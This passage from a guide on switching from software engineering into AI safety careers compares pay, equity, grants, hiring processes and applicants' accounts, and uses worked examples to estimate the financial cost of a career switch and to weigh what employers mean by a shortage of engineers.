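Both statements are too general. The job board puts Redwood's staff at ten or fewer, yet Redwood offers as much as a frontier laboratory before shares, and even its IT administrator would earn $250,000 to $300,000. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with top AI labs, and the advertised ranges support that. The institute has a little over 30 staff, yet it fits BlueDot's description much better, so an organisation's size is a poor guide to its pay. Someone new to the field should also expect an offer in the lower half of a wide range, since employers usually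 keep the top for people with a track record in the work.

Government institutes pay under public-sector rules and don't offer shares. Salaries at the AI Security Institute should be compared with other British salaries. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that the median software engineer in the UK earned about 40% less than one in the US, so a London engineer probably gives up less pay by joining the institute than one who moves from California.

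Shares make the frontier laboratories' offers hard to compare with the rest. An engineer at a listed company can normally sell her shares once she owns them, so they are almost as good as cash. Shares in an unlisted company are worth less to her than their stated price, because she can sell only when the company arranges a sale, and by then the price may have fallen. OpenAI and Anthropic mention equity in these advertisements but don't give amounts. An offer might include shares worth $400,000 on paper, which she receives in equal parts over four years. They would add $100,000 a year if the price holds, $50,000 if it halves, and nothing if she leaves before the first shares become hers. She can give the shares some value when comparing two offers, but should count them as zero when working out whether she can pay her mortgage.

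### A formula for the expected cost

The expected cost is what the switch would cost on average if many people in the same position tried it:

**C = S × m/12 + E + p × H × (S − N) + (1 − p) × S × r/12**

- C is the expected cost, in dollars before tax.
- S is the yearly salary in the old job.
- N is the yearly salary in the new job.
- m is the number of months without pay while studying and applying.
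- E is the cost of study, such as computing time, fees and travel.
- p is the probability of getting a job in the field.
- H is the number of years for which the pay gap counts.
- r is the number of months without pay while returning to the old career, if the switch fails.

For example, an engineer who earns $250,000 might hope for a job at $160,000, near the bottom of the institute's range for senior research engineers. She takes six months off, spends $5,000 on study and has a 30% chance of success. She counts the pay gap over three years and expects to need three months to find an ordinary engineering job again if she fails.

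1. Six months without pay cost $125,000.
2. Study costs $5,000.
3. The pay gap is $90,000 a year, or $270,000 over three years. At a 30% chance, that adds $81,000.
4. Three months of job hunting after a failure cost $62,500. At a 70% chance, that adds $43,750.

The total is $254,750. If she studies alongside her job instead, she keeps her salary while studying and has no career break to return from, so only the $5,000 and the $81,000 remain. With the same chance of success, her expected cost is $86,000.

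The 30% is only for illustration. It should be her chance of success over the whole attempt, including every application. Few people can estimate that well, so the table shows results for other values, with dollar amounts rounded to the nearest thousand. The last two columns divide the expected cost by the chance of success.

| Chance of success | Expected cost, quitting | Expected cost, keeping the job | Cost per success, quitting | Cost per success, keeping the job |
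|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $213,000 | $32,000 | $2,133,000 | $320,000 |
| 30% | $255,000 | $86,000 | $849,000 | $287,000 |
| 50% | $296,000 | $140,000 | $593,000 | $280,000 |
| 80% | $359,000 | $221,000 | $448,000 | $276,000 |

The expected cost rises with the chance of success because, in this example, a successful switch means three years on a lower salary, which she would accept in return for the work she wanted. A failed attempt costs her $192,500 if she quit and $5,000 if she didn't, and she gains little from it either way.

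The main argument for quitting is that full-time study could improve her chances. If it raised them from 30% to 50%, quitting would add about $210,000 to her expected cost, or more than $1 million for each additional success. Quitting therefore makes financial sense only if her job leaves her no time to study or if somebody else pays for much of the time off.

Advertised salaries change the answer a great deal. The next table uses the midpoint of each employer's range and keeps the other assumptions, including the 30% chance. For a more ordinary old salary, it uses $192,000, the median for 1,983 software engineering posts. The job board Fast AI Jobs gave that figure in its listing for Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Engineer, Safeguards ML Infrastructure* (2026). The board specialises in AI, so many engineers elsewhere earn less.

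| Old salary | New salary | Expected cost, quitting | Expected cost, keeping the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350,000, senior engineer at a large technology company | $200,000, institute | $376,000 | $140,000 |
| $192,000, job-board median | $200,000, institute | $127,000 | Gain of $2,000 |
| $250,000, engineer in the example | $285,000, OpenAI safety software engineer | $142,000 | Gain of $27,000 |
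| $250,000, engineer in the example | $425,000, Anthropic alignment team | $16,000 | Gain of $153,000 |

The Anthropic figures look tempting mostly because they assume a 30% chance of getting the job, which is generous for a newcomer. At 5%, quitting to try for it would cost her about $163,000 on average, because the high salary adds little to the sum when she probably won't get it.

A freelancer can use the formula too, but m is easy to underestimate. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) writes that she treated her paid web design work like a side project for six months. She volunteered for two safety organisations, redesigning an events page and a whole website. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no confirmed paid work in the field. For someone who halves their paid hours for six months, m is three, even though they never stopped working.

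The formula ignores tax, which makes the loss of take-home pay smaller than the loss of salary. It also ignores health insurance, pension contributions and any shares in the old employer that the engineer would forfeit by leaving. The largest omission may be slower promotion for an engineer who later returns. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours review, who had long experience at a large technology company, guessed that leaving for a young start-up and returning two years later would cost about $2 million in lifetime earnings. That guess was based on intuition, not data, and applies to people who were on course for very senior posts, but it is far more than the $62,500 that a failed attempt adds in the example.

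Savings should cover a failed attempt and a slow job search, not just the expected cost. If the engineer's household spends $7,000 a month and has no other income, a failed attempt requires nine months of spending plus the $5,000, or $68,000. If finding an ordinary job takes six months instead of three, she needs $89,000. She should have the larger sum before she resigns, because an applicant with only a month's savings left can't afford to turn down a bad offer.

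### Career transition grants

A career transition grant can replace part of the lost salary. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000 and pay for a period of full-time work towards a career in AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot reports 84 grants totaling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. A grant of that size would replace half the salary the engineer loses in her six months off and reduce her expected cost from $255,000 to about $192,000, before any tax on the grant.

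Applying for a BlueDot grant takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes about two weeks. BlueDot looks for evidence that applicants have already started, such as research, technical work or writing, though it also considers strong work from another field. Recipients send weekly updates and can't keep even a part-time job during the grant. If they find a full-time job, they return any unspent money. BlueDot rarely pays for a master's degree or doctorate, and it can't send money to 23 countries, including India, China and Russia.

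An engineer who keeps her job can apply for the smaller Rapid Grants instead. According to BlueDot's *Grants*, these go up to $20,000 and take about 15 minutes to apply for, and 1,359 projects and events have received a total of $4.3 million. The average grant is about $3,200, which would pay for a good deal of computing time for a replication but hardly for a month off work.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is open to people in any country and at any career stage. It was once an early-career programme, according to the Open Philanthropy version of the page. Its examples of possible applicants include a software engineer who wants three months to earn security certificates, a recent physics PhD who needs six months to learn machine learning, and a professor taking a year's sabbatical. Coefficient Giving doesn't state a minimum or maximum amount and tries to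 review proposals within six weeks.

BlueDot doesn't require applicants to show they couldn't switch without the money, as long as the grant would make the switch faster, more ambitious or more likely. Coefficient Giving wants to fund people who can't otherwise find enough money, and may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support from elsewhere. It doesn't explain how it treats personal savings, so a well-paid engineer should say in her budget which costs she could cover herself and what the grant would change.

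Coefficient Giving also expects recipients to report other income. Under Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, a recipient who takes a full-time job before the grant period ends normally has to return a share of the grant proportional to the time left. If she received $60,000 for six months and started work after four, she would owe $20,000. She may already have spent part of the grant on a laptop or a course, so it would be safer to keep the $20,000 in reserve.

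Alexandra Souly, a past recipient of a Coefficient Giving grant, worked on cloud automation as a software engineer at Microsoft. She left her job after a BlueDot course, and the grant paid for a summer of study and a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She then interned at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where she helped write StrongREJECT, a widely used test of resistance to jailbreaks, and joined the UK AI Security Institute. Her switch took much longer than a six-month career break. Coefficient Giving chose her as a success story, so her case shows what a grant can make possible, but readers can't use it to estimate their own chances.

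Neither funder publishes the share of applicants it accepts. Three of the experienced people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had won a grant or a place on a paid fellowship. One interviewee who had made the switch called transition grants opaque and hard to navigate from the outside. That complaint is now partly out of date. Anyone can apply to BlueDot, which in April 2026 mainly considered people from its own courses and community, and both funders describe what they look for in some detail. Applicants still can't find out how many people compete for the money, and Coefficient Giving promises a reply but not an explanation.

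Applying to both Coefficient Giving and BlueDot may also improve the chance of funding less than it seems. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate its applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, though it would still make the final decisions. During such a period, the same weakness in a plan could easily lead to both applications being rejected. It is sensible to apply while still employed and resign only after a grant has been confirmed in writing.

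### Location, visas and care

Many of the best-paid jobs are in or near San Francisco. OpenAI's agent safety researchers work in the office three days a week. Anthropic expects staff to be in an office at least a quarter of the time and prefers people in the Bay Area for its alignment team. Its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, was hiring only in San Francisco. METR's jobs are on site in Berkeley. The non-profit institute hires remotely in most countries if the person's working day overlaps with Berkeley's by two hours, but it pays the least of these employers, so an engineer who can't move may have to accept a larger pay gap.

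A foreign applicant should ask about a visa before spending weeks on work tests. Anthropic sponsors visas and employs an immigration lawyer, but warns that it can't get one for every role and candidate. In the US, an annual limit applies to most new H-1B visas, the usual kind for skilled workers, but some non-profit research organisations are exempt. METR said in a 2024 job advertisement that it could probably use this exemption. Visa rules change, so an applicant should ask whether that is still true. A person interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* pointed out that in-person work tests lasting several days are also hard for people who need a visa or can't get away from existing commitments.

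OpenAI and Anthropic help new staff relocate, and METR pays a stipend for moving to the Bay Area, but this help doesn't replace a partner's income. If the engineer's partner earns $90,000 a year and needs four months to find work after the move, the family loses another $30,000. At a 30% chance of moving, this adds $9,000 to the expected cost, but if they do move, they need the full $30,000 in savings. They may also lose free childcare from grandparents.

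People who care for children or parents often can't use the most obvious help. BlueDot's grants require a full-time commitment, which rules out a parent who is free only in school hours. Coefficient Giving has been more flexible, funding Robi Rahman, a former chemical engineer, for four months of part-time study and internships while he finished a master's degree in data science. Paid leave also matters, and METR offers new parents 21 weeks. A commenter on Marais's post mentions a mentor who was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn. Marais hoped for openings that don't require people to relocate for months. For someone with family obligations, a remote or local job may be worth more than one in California that pays $100,000 more.

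### Keeping the job and donating

An engineer who decides against the switch can keep her salary and give part of it away, which effective altruists call earning to give. 80,000 Hours considers this a good option but usually prefers direct work, partly because one good engineer may help an organization get more out of a budget of tens of millions of dollars. Its review cites Chris Olah of Anthropic, who said a systems researcher there could easily make the company at least 10% more efficient. On a budget of $30 million a year, that would be worth $3 million, more than almost any engineer could donate.

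That argument assumes that the engineer gets the job and does it much better than the next candidate would. The first assumption matters a lot in this example. A 30% chance of three years' work averages 0.9 years, so each expected year costs about $283,000 if she quits and about $96,000 if she studies alongside her job. If she gave $283,000 to an organisation that pays $160,000 a year, it could employ someone else for well over a year and a half, ignoring overheads, and would still have the salary it would have paid her. So if she would really donate the money, donating is better than quitting unless she is considerably better than the person hired with her money. Studying in the evenings compares much more favourably, since $96,000 would pay for only about seven months of someone else's work.

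Most people who stayed in their jobs to donate would give less than the pay cut they avoided, which favours switching. An engineer on $250,000 who gives 10% donates $25,000 a year. Her employer may match it, but large technology companies often cap matching at around $10,000, so the total might be $35,000. That is less than three months of a $160,000 salary. Her donation does little for an organisation that has money but can't find good engineers. It may do more than her application if the organisation has hundreds of good applicants and can't afford to hire them.

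She can donate while she studies in the evenings and stop if she takes a lower-paid job, so her choice between donating and switching careers doesn't have to be permanent. Someone who joins Anthropic may be able to do both, because the company offers to match equity donations, though their value is as uncertain as that of the shares.

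## Applying and being assessed as an experienced outsider

The chance of success in the cost formula depends partly on how employers judge applications from people they don't know. The payments engineer is used to recruiters who recognise her employer's name and managers who know what it takes to rewrite a large program. The coding tests in AI safety will be familiar to her, but other parts of the process may not be.

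### The stages of a hiring process

OpenAI's *Interview guide* covers every job at the company. Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process* covers every job at Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI. GovAI's *Hiring Specialist* advertises one non-technical job at a London think tank.

| Stage | OpenAI | Epoch AI | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sift | CV, usually within a week | Anonymised answers on the form, before CVs | Written application |
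| Screening | Call with a recruiter or manager | Task of 20 minutes to a few hours | None listed |
| Main test | Paired coding, take-home project or technical test | 5–10 paid hours, marked anonymously | Paid remote work test |
| Interviews | 4–6 hours with 4–6 people | 1–3 staff, before the main test | One |
| References | Sometimes, near the decision | None listed | With the interview |

Reviewers at Epoch AI read an applicant's answers before seeing her career history, which helps outsiders with unfamiliar careers. Where the CV comes first, it has to be quick to understand. One person interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, the 2026 interview study, said each CV gets 30 seconds. The payments engineer should therefore put the benchmark she added to inspect-evals at the top, with a link. She should also replace "Led the ledger migration", which means little outside her company,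 with "led a team that rewrote a large Python service running on Kubernetes", which describes work a safety team also does. She shouldn't copy the advertisement's wording, though, because recruiters in the study had become suspicious of CVs that match a job too exactly. One had met applicants who couldn't talk about the experience on their own CV.

People who hire disagree about what an early rejection means. The founder of Apollo Research applied for several safety jobs in 2022, during a doctorate in machine learning. He expected to find one easily, but employers turned him down. A year later he was running Apollo's hiring and had conducted 70 to 100 interviews. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), he tells applicants who never reach an interview that they clearly aren't ready and should probably build skills for six months. A MATS mentor objected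 in the comments that CV screening is very noisy and favours people with easily recognised credentials. The mentor sets applicants a ten-hour task and accepts many who look mediocre on paper. The mentor is probably closer to the truth for experienced outsiders, since their CVs are the hardest to interpret. Asking someone who has hired in the field to read the CV also takes much less time than six months of study.

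At the technical stage, OpenAI looks for good design, clean code, speed and thorough tests, and wants applicants to explain their thinking. Most backend engineers already do everything but the explaining at work, and they can practise that with a colleague. Apollo's founder warns applicants against spending all their time on LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, and recommends a project that uses the same skills as the job. He found it very hard for anyone to fake being a good machine-learning engineer for 60 minutes. Coding scores predicted mentors' ratings poorly at MATS, so failing a puzzle test is weak evidence that someone would do the job badly. But failing still ends the application, so a few evenings of puzzles make sense if the employer uses them.

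Doing well in a work trial takes judgement as well as skill. One organisation in the interview study found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in its trials, while someone with a less obvious background did well by setting priorities, being thorough and making decisions independently. An engineer who has ten hours to find out why an evaluation gives unstable scores should keep the last hour for writing down which causes she ruled out and what she didn't test. Before agreeing to a trial, she should ask how long it really takes, whether the employer pays and what it assesses. In one account from the study, the test covered a different skill from the main one in the job description.

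The values interview tests whether the applicant understands and cares about AI risk. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that managers want people who can explain from their own perspective why the work matters, and whose career choices ideally reflect that. "AI could be dangerous and I want to help" gives an interviewer nothing to discuss. The payments engineer could say that companies may let AI agents move money before anyone can tell when an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. She could add that she has seen fraud go unnoticed for months, and that she doesn't know whether monitoring would catch a model that was aware of being monitored. Apollo's founder advises applicants to decide before the process starts that they will be honest throughout, because people who panic in an interview are tempted to exaggerate.

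Employers usually check references last. Her old manager can vouch for ten years of work, but employers in this small field give a lot of weight to referees they know, so she could also list the maintainer who reviewed her benchmark.

### What 25 interviews found

The interview study gives the most detailed picture of how experienced outsiders fare, with accounts of the application process from 18 people hoping to switch into the field and 7 leaders and recruiters.

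Employers have plenty of applicants. One organisation had 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and one manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage. Yet posts stayed open for months. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial, which was more than the candidate would have expected for a more senior post in another industry. Another candidate completed weeks of forms and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted.

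The interviewers think part of the problem is that candidates and employers can't interpret each other's signals. Nine candidates did not know which signals counted. Someone with ten years in product work was advised to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count or whom to build it with. Another candidate tried describing the same experience differently depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about competence or shared aims.

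Three organisations struggled to interpret credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described values questions that measured familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. A recruiter had to screen for "taste" and "judgment" without an agreed definition of either. In a comment on the study, a reader with more than 20 years in public health wrote that several people had told her former government employees were too rigid for AI work. She replied that public health staff constantly make decisions on new problems with too little information.

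Rejected candidates also learned little from applying. Seven interviewees wanted better feedback because they couldn't tell whether they were rejected for a missing skill, bad timing or a badly worded form. In the study's example of wasted effort, 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, so the 499 who are rejected spend 1,996 hours in total. Even if nine in ten applicants let an AI system write the application, the rest still spend about 200 hours.

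Seven of the 18 came to feel they couldn't keep investing in the switch. Five had put their energy into their own projects, such as a consultancy or a new organisation, and three more were considering it.

These numbers are too small to give rates for the whole field, and the study is probably biased towards people who found the switch hard. The 18 worked in technology, policy, law, healthcare, communications, education and other professions, so probably few were engineers. An engineer's technical skill is easier to check than a policy adviser's, because others can run her code. Unread credentials may therefore be less of a problem for her, but she still has to show that she understands AI risk. The study also didn't separate people who had found a job from those still looking, so we can't tell from it what the successful ones did differently.

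### Why employers are cautious

Some employers would rather leave a post empty than fill it with the wrong person. Their argument is strongest for small teams. Suppose an organisation of ten hires an engineer who needs constant direction. If a manager it can't easily spare spends ten hours a week on her for six months, that takes about 260 hours, and then the organisation has to start its search again. The interviewers acknowledge that a bad hire can also do harm where the work is sensitive.

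An empty post also does harm, since eight months without an engineer means eight months of work that nobody does. One reader of the study, who had worked in heavily regulated financial firms, said these firms largely accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about unfilled posts. The risk of a wrong hire justifies a demanding work test, but it hardly justifies eight stages. Apollo's founder says the usual evidence is a CV and three to ten hours of interviews, and he was surprised by how well he could judge people in so little time. Applicants can reduce the employer's risk by offering to start with a short contract or a small piece of voluntary work.

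### What Successif has learned from its clients

According to Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*, many of the service's clients sent a few applications, had a couple of introductory calls and then lost heart. Successif tells them to expect to make far more attempts, especially if their expertise is narrow, because fewer jobs fit it. One client set monthly targets for failure, such as five rejected applications and five unanswered messages.

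Successif's advisers have also seen people study too much because a course feels safer than an application. They call this "productive procrastination" and recommend producing evidence of real work instead, for example by replicating a paper, building an evaluation or advising an organisation for free. One client volunteered for four organisations that had not advertised the work, offering each something specific it needed. The commitments ranged from a single two-hour workshop to an hour a week for three months, and the client later received an invitation to join an advisory board.

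Successif thinks meeting people works much better than applying for twenty vacancies that attract many applicants. One client spoke to about 100 people before a referral led to a suitable job, though others needed only a few conversations. Apollo's founder, however, thinks hiring is mostly fair and a network won't help someone who can't do the work. He was hiring technical staff, whereas Successif advises people from many professions, including a school principal who received an offer to manage research at a policy think tank. An engineer can follow both pieces of advice by asking a researcher to criticise an experiment she has already run. The conversation improves her work and shows the researcher what she can do.

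Successif's observations are useful because it has advised more than 200 people, but they describe its own clients, and it doesn't report how many found jobs. It also can't show that networking helped the clients who did it, because those with strong skills may find it easier to get people to talk to them.

### Accounts by engineers who tried

In *About Jay Bailey*, Bailey describes himself as a former software engineer from Brisbane who moved into alignment. He had three and a half years of experience, including eighteen months at Amazon, which is slightly short of mid-career. A charity gave him a retraining grant worth 75% of his contractor pay. According to *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, he had thought he needed a full linear algebra course before starting PyTorch, but learned from people at laboratories that he didn't. He then won a place at MATS.

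The next year went less smoothly. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Bailey writes that he had aimed to get into MATS when he should have aimed to do good research on a particular subject. Once there, he spent time on maths, his weakness, instead of engineering. He then turned to interpretability and accepted six months' funding for it, but found he wasn't suited to the research. Eventually he took over engineering tasks from his collaborator, Joseph Bloom.

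Bailey explains why this helped even if Bloom was better at both. Suppose that in a week Bailey can produce one unit of research or one of engineering, while Bloom can produce five of research or two of engineering. A unit of engineering takes Bloom half a week, in which he could have done two and a half units of research. If Bailey does it instead, the project loses one unit of Bailey's research but gains two and a half of Bloom's, a net gain of one and a half. The British government's AI task force later hired Bailey for work that used his engineering skills and his experience with language models.

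Another developer, with several years of senior experience, gave themselves six months in 2022 to become a research engineer at an AI laboratory. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* covers more than two years, and by the end they were still working independently. They had spent too long on theory and then put 453 hours into one project. It led to a workshop paper, but they thought it should have ended months earlier. About three weeks' work on an evaluation for the UK's AI safety institute, which paid a bounty for it, helped them more than either MATS or ARENA. This supports Successif's preference for real work over courses, though war and emigration also disrupted the developer's plans.

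*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) gives the opposite advice about when to apply. Its author, a software developer in southern Japan, tried for four years to become an alignment researcher and had nine months of funding from the researcher Paul Christiano. He stopped in March 2020, after two funds rejected him. He writes that his biggest strategic mistake was probably trying to produce results and get hired from the start, instead of spending two years on the basics of machine learning. Nine months later he added that projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area.

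His regret is consistent with Successif's warning about too much study, because he lacked something the work required. He wanted to do research with only a bachelor's degree, and he knew less maths and machine learning than most young researchers in the field. He was also unwilling to leave Japan, for family reasons. An engineer who already meets the requirements of an infrastructure post has much less reason to study more before applying. If she lacks a skill that several advertisements for the job she wants require, she should learn it, and otherwise she can apply.

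*An AI safety career switch postmortem* is by a developer with about five years' experience who took a master's degree in Canada to move into AI policy. They applied for every related government job and to every company connected with the International AI Safety Report that had vacancies, but didn't get a single interview. They can't reconcile this with the officials and researchers who had told them they were very well qualified. People who aren't hiring can easily be generous, so it's better to ask them what would stop them from interviewing the candidate. The account provides little evidence about engineering jobs, since the developer had left engineering.

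After seven months of applications, a recent graduate concluded in *Stop Applying And Get To Work* that people facing repeated rejection should find a project they believe in and offer it specific help, such as correcting mistakes on an organisation's website. Several readers pointed out that people with children or debts can't work unpaid, and one suggested four to eight hours a week alongside a job. The part-time arrangement suits the payments engineer because she keeps her salary while a team gets to know her work.

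All such accounts are subject to survivorship bias, the error of judging a path only by the people who reached the end of it. Suppose 100 engineers try to switch and 20 succeed. If half of those who succeed write about it, but only one in twenty of the others do, a reader will find ten stories of success and four of failure, which suggests a success rate of 71% instead of 20%. The bias also distorts the advice. Nearly everyone who got a job kept applying after rejections, because those who stopped gave up the chance of a later offer. But many people who failed also kept applying, so persistence may be necessary without improving anyone's chances by much. Bailey wrote about his mistakes partly to counter this bias, but he still wrote as someone who had found a job.

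### Common mistakes and how to notice them

People who study for too long before applying often take course after course without being able to name a vacancy that the next one would help them get. Apollo's founder suggests applying if you would accept the job and expect to pass the first screening, and thinks even that may be too strict. Engineers who apply early also learn which tests employers set, which they can't learn with much certainty from any course.

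Another mistake is to apply for research posts with evidence only of engineering. The CV describes systems, users and uptime, but no experiment that the applicant ran to answer a question. In *Deco's quick takes*, a 36-year-old iOS engineer who had recently lost their job describes noticing this mismatch in time. While starting an application to a part-time research programme, Deco realised that they wanted to build tools for researchers and had little interest in writing papers or seeking funding. An engineer who does want a research post should send one small, finished experiment with the application, even if its result was negative.

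It is harder for an applicant to notice that she has no view of her own on AI risk, because if she is well read she can repeat the standard arguments fluently. A simple check is to write half a page on which risk seems most serious, what might reduce it and which common claim in the field seems wrong. If the half page would suit an application to any AI company equally well, it needs more work. Interviewers may disagree with her view, but they will have something to question her about.

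An engineer should also decide before she starts when she will stop. Bailey planned to leave the field if he failed to get a job and two funders turned him down. The payments engineer could instead set a limit on applications. If each had an independent 10% chance of leading to an interview, she would have about a 21% chance of getting no interviews from 15 applications, so she could conclude little from that. The chance of getting none from 30 is only about 4%, so if that happened, she should conclude that her CV or her choice of jobs is wrong. She could then ask someone who hires to look at both, send ten more applications, and stop if she still gets no interviews.

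## Checking the guides' claims about demand for experienced engineers

An engineer who has set a limit on her applications still has to decide whether the first 15 are worth the effort. Most guides encourage her by saying that the field is short of experienced engineers. "Short" can mean several things, and an employer that rejects hundreds of applicants may still be truthful in saying it is short of engineers.

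### Four meanings of demand

| Meaning | What would measure it | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open posts | Number of advertisements | Posts that employers fill privately; number of applicants |
| Unfilled posts | Months from advertisement to hire; searches that end without a hire | Whether the cause is a lack of skill, low pay or a very high standard |
| Value of one more good hire | Extra work done, compared with the next-best candidate | Whether the employer has the money and managers to hire anyone |
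| An applicant's chance of a job | Offers divided by applicants of similar ability | How useful the work would be |

Suppose an organisation advertises one engineering post and 500 people apply, 25 of whom could do the job well. If the organisation chooses one of those 25 more or less at random, each of them has a 4% chance of being hired, compared with 0.2% for an applicant picked at random from all 500.

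The hire may still be very valuable. Suppose the new engineer saves $600,000 a year in computing costs, and the runner-up would have saved $570,000. The employer is right to value good engineers, but her taking the job adds $30,000 a year, because the runner-up would have saved the rest.

If the standard is higher, perhaps only two of the 500 pass. If both accept other offers, the post stays open for months, and the employer reports a shortage despite rejecting 498 people. A third person who could pass would almost certainly get the job. The number of posts can also understate demand. An organisation that could use five more engineers, but whose only manager has time for one, will advertise one post.

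People apply more than once, so 4% is too low an estimate for a whole job search. If 20 employers each ran a search like this one and decided independently, a qualified engineer who applied to all of them would have about a 56% chance of at least one offer. If the same 25 people applied to every employer and each took at most one job, 20 of them would find work. But employers may all prefer the same few people, in which case everyone else gains little from sending more applications.

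### 2021: interviews for anyone who could pass the test

Jones wrote in November 2021 that major safety laboratories wanted to interview, that same day, anyone who could write a substantial pull request for a big machine-learning library. This claim is about unfilled posts and the value of a hire, both of which Jones knew first-hand at Anthropic, and he had heard the same from several other organisations. An employee of Cohere, another language-model company, commented that its safety team was growing fast and that a lack of such engineers was one of its main bottlenecks.

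Redwood Research had just run admissions for a machine-learning training camp, and a reader in the same comment thread quoted its rejection letter. According to the letter, about 500 people applied, and Redwood raised the number of places from 20 to 30, enough for 6% of them. Redwood told the rejected applicants that many of them seemed very promising and competent. A self-taught web developer wrote that they had spent four frustrating years looking for a way into the field. In their experience, people in the field called AI risk an emergency but let only the very best programmers who were already in the right place work on it.

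None of this refutes Jones. The camp taught people who wanted to enter the field, so its 500 applicants probably included many who would have failed his test. Anthropic had just rejected another reader, but for a research role, and Jones had warned that engineers do worse when they apply for those. The thread does show that a stranger could easily read "we lack great engineers" as "we lack engineers".

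Anthropic narrowed the offer further by requiring people to work in its office, although it sponsored visas. When a reader in Ukraine asked about remote work, Jones thought it unlikely for the foreseeable future. An experienced engineer who was raising a child and could only work part-time from home decided not to apply. Jones's claim was probably right for the small group of engineers who could pass his test and move. He published no figures on who took up the invitation, so the size of that group is unknown.

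### 2022: a shortage and a queue

80,000 Hours made the claim more general in February 2022. It wrote that the most advanced AI safety research had a shortage of software engineers, and the experts it had consulted expected engineering to remain a key bottleneck for many years.

The evidence behind this was narrower than the claim. Many people at the organisations 80,000 Hours wrote about had told it that they struggled to hire "extremely talented" engineers, and they also wanted people who believed in the mission. Small organisations often employed only one or two engineers, so they needed someone who could maintain all the software with little help. An employer with those requirements can struggle to fill a job even when many good engineers apply. Chris Olah's estimate that one systems researcher could make Anthropic 10% more efficient has the same limit, because it would be just as true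 however many engineers had applied for the job.

Pay and security explain part of the difficulty. The former big-company engineer who estimated that a failed move would mean $2 million in lost earnings also said that large technology companies keep their best people by paying at the top of the market and making it easy for those who leave to come back. He guessed that a top performer who stayed had a 40–60% chance of being able to donate more than $1 million a year in the last ten years of their career, and that a young start-up had about a 20% chance of surviving five years and being effective. He stressed that these were intuitions. If his guesses are roughly right, non-profits in 2022 were short of such engineers at the pay and risk they could offer, and more career guides would not have fixed the shortage.

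*How can I work toward AI alignment as a software engineer?*, an answer on the AI risk website AISafety.info, calls these jobs competitive because so many of the people interested in alignment are software engineers. The answer is undated but was online by October 2024, so it may describe a more crowded field than the one 80,000 Hours wrote about. Both accounts can be right, since 80,000 Hours reported that employers could not find people at the very top, and AISafety.info warned that everyone below that level would face competition.

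There was therefore a real shortage, but only of a small group of engineers, and 80,000 Hours described it too broadly. Its forecast that the shortage would last for many years is harder to judge because, although employers kept advertising engineering jobs, nobody has published how long those jobs took to fill.

### 2024: who wanted whom

Based on its 2024 interviews, MATS ranked demand separately for each type of employer instead of reporting a general "shortage". The table uses MATS's three types of worker: Iterators run experiments, Connectors create research agendas and Amplifiers manage.

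| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier laboratories | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Universities also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than the laboratories and small organisations did. MATS found that demand at the laboratories was strongest for Iterators with a lot of machine-learning experience, because the safety teams had a backlog of experiments. The smallest organisations were mostly short of money, and their founders managed the staff themselves. This stopped working when they reached about 20 staff, and they began to look for Amplifiers.

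The table has no row for backend engineers without research experience. The closest match is machine-learning engineers, whom small organisations ranked second, but a backend engineer would still have to learn machine learning. An engineering manager is better placed, because growing organisations ranked Amplifiers first and often hired them from outside the field.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the report undervalued research engineers, and said one of the team's recent papers would have been impossible without them. This person also said management was the most important role the team was hiring for that spring. One of the report's authors replied that research engineers were a kind of Iterator, and that each new manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. Many interviewees had told MATS that they would like around 50 more Iterators, ten or so Amplifiers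 to manage them, and only one or two Connectors. They were describing the hires they would value, and did not necessarily have 50 posts to fill. The same author said the limits were managers and money.

Funders of independent researchers, by contrast, thought they already had plenty of talented applicants, and they wanted more of those applicants to work on existing agendas.

The ranking can help readers decide how to present themselves, but outsiders can't test it because MATS gave no names or numbers of posts. The interviewees' predictions about future needs also conflicted. When a reader asked in 2026 how well the report had held up, its successor's author thought it was "directionally correct" but said MATS had not explicitly checked. Ryan Kidd said in 2026 that research managers are hard to find, which fits the report's emphasis on Amplifiers, but he runs the organisation that did the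 interviews.

### Counting vacancies

Job advertisements are the only part of demand that outsiders can count. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, its job board listed an average of 63 AI-related posts a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, and January 2025 set a record. 80,000 Hours says part of the rise may come from better searching for vacancies. Most of the posts were for people with one to nine years' experience. Employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but they may not advertise such jobs.

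*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers postings on the same board from March 2023 to March 2026. 80,000 Hours labels each posting with the main skills it requires. The last column, calculated from Zurek's figures, counts engineering postings without the research label.

| Employer | All postings | With software engineering | With engineering and research | Engineering without research |
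|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the board | 3,654 | 758 (21%) | 362 | 396 |
| AI companies | 645 | 253 (39%) | 111 | 142 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 71 (33%) | 45 | 26 |

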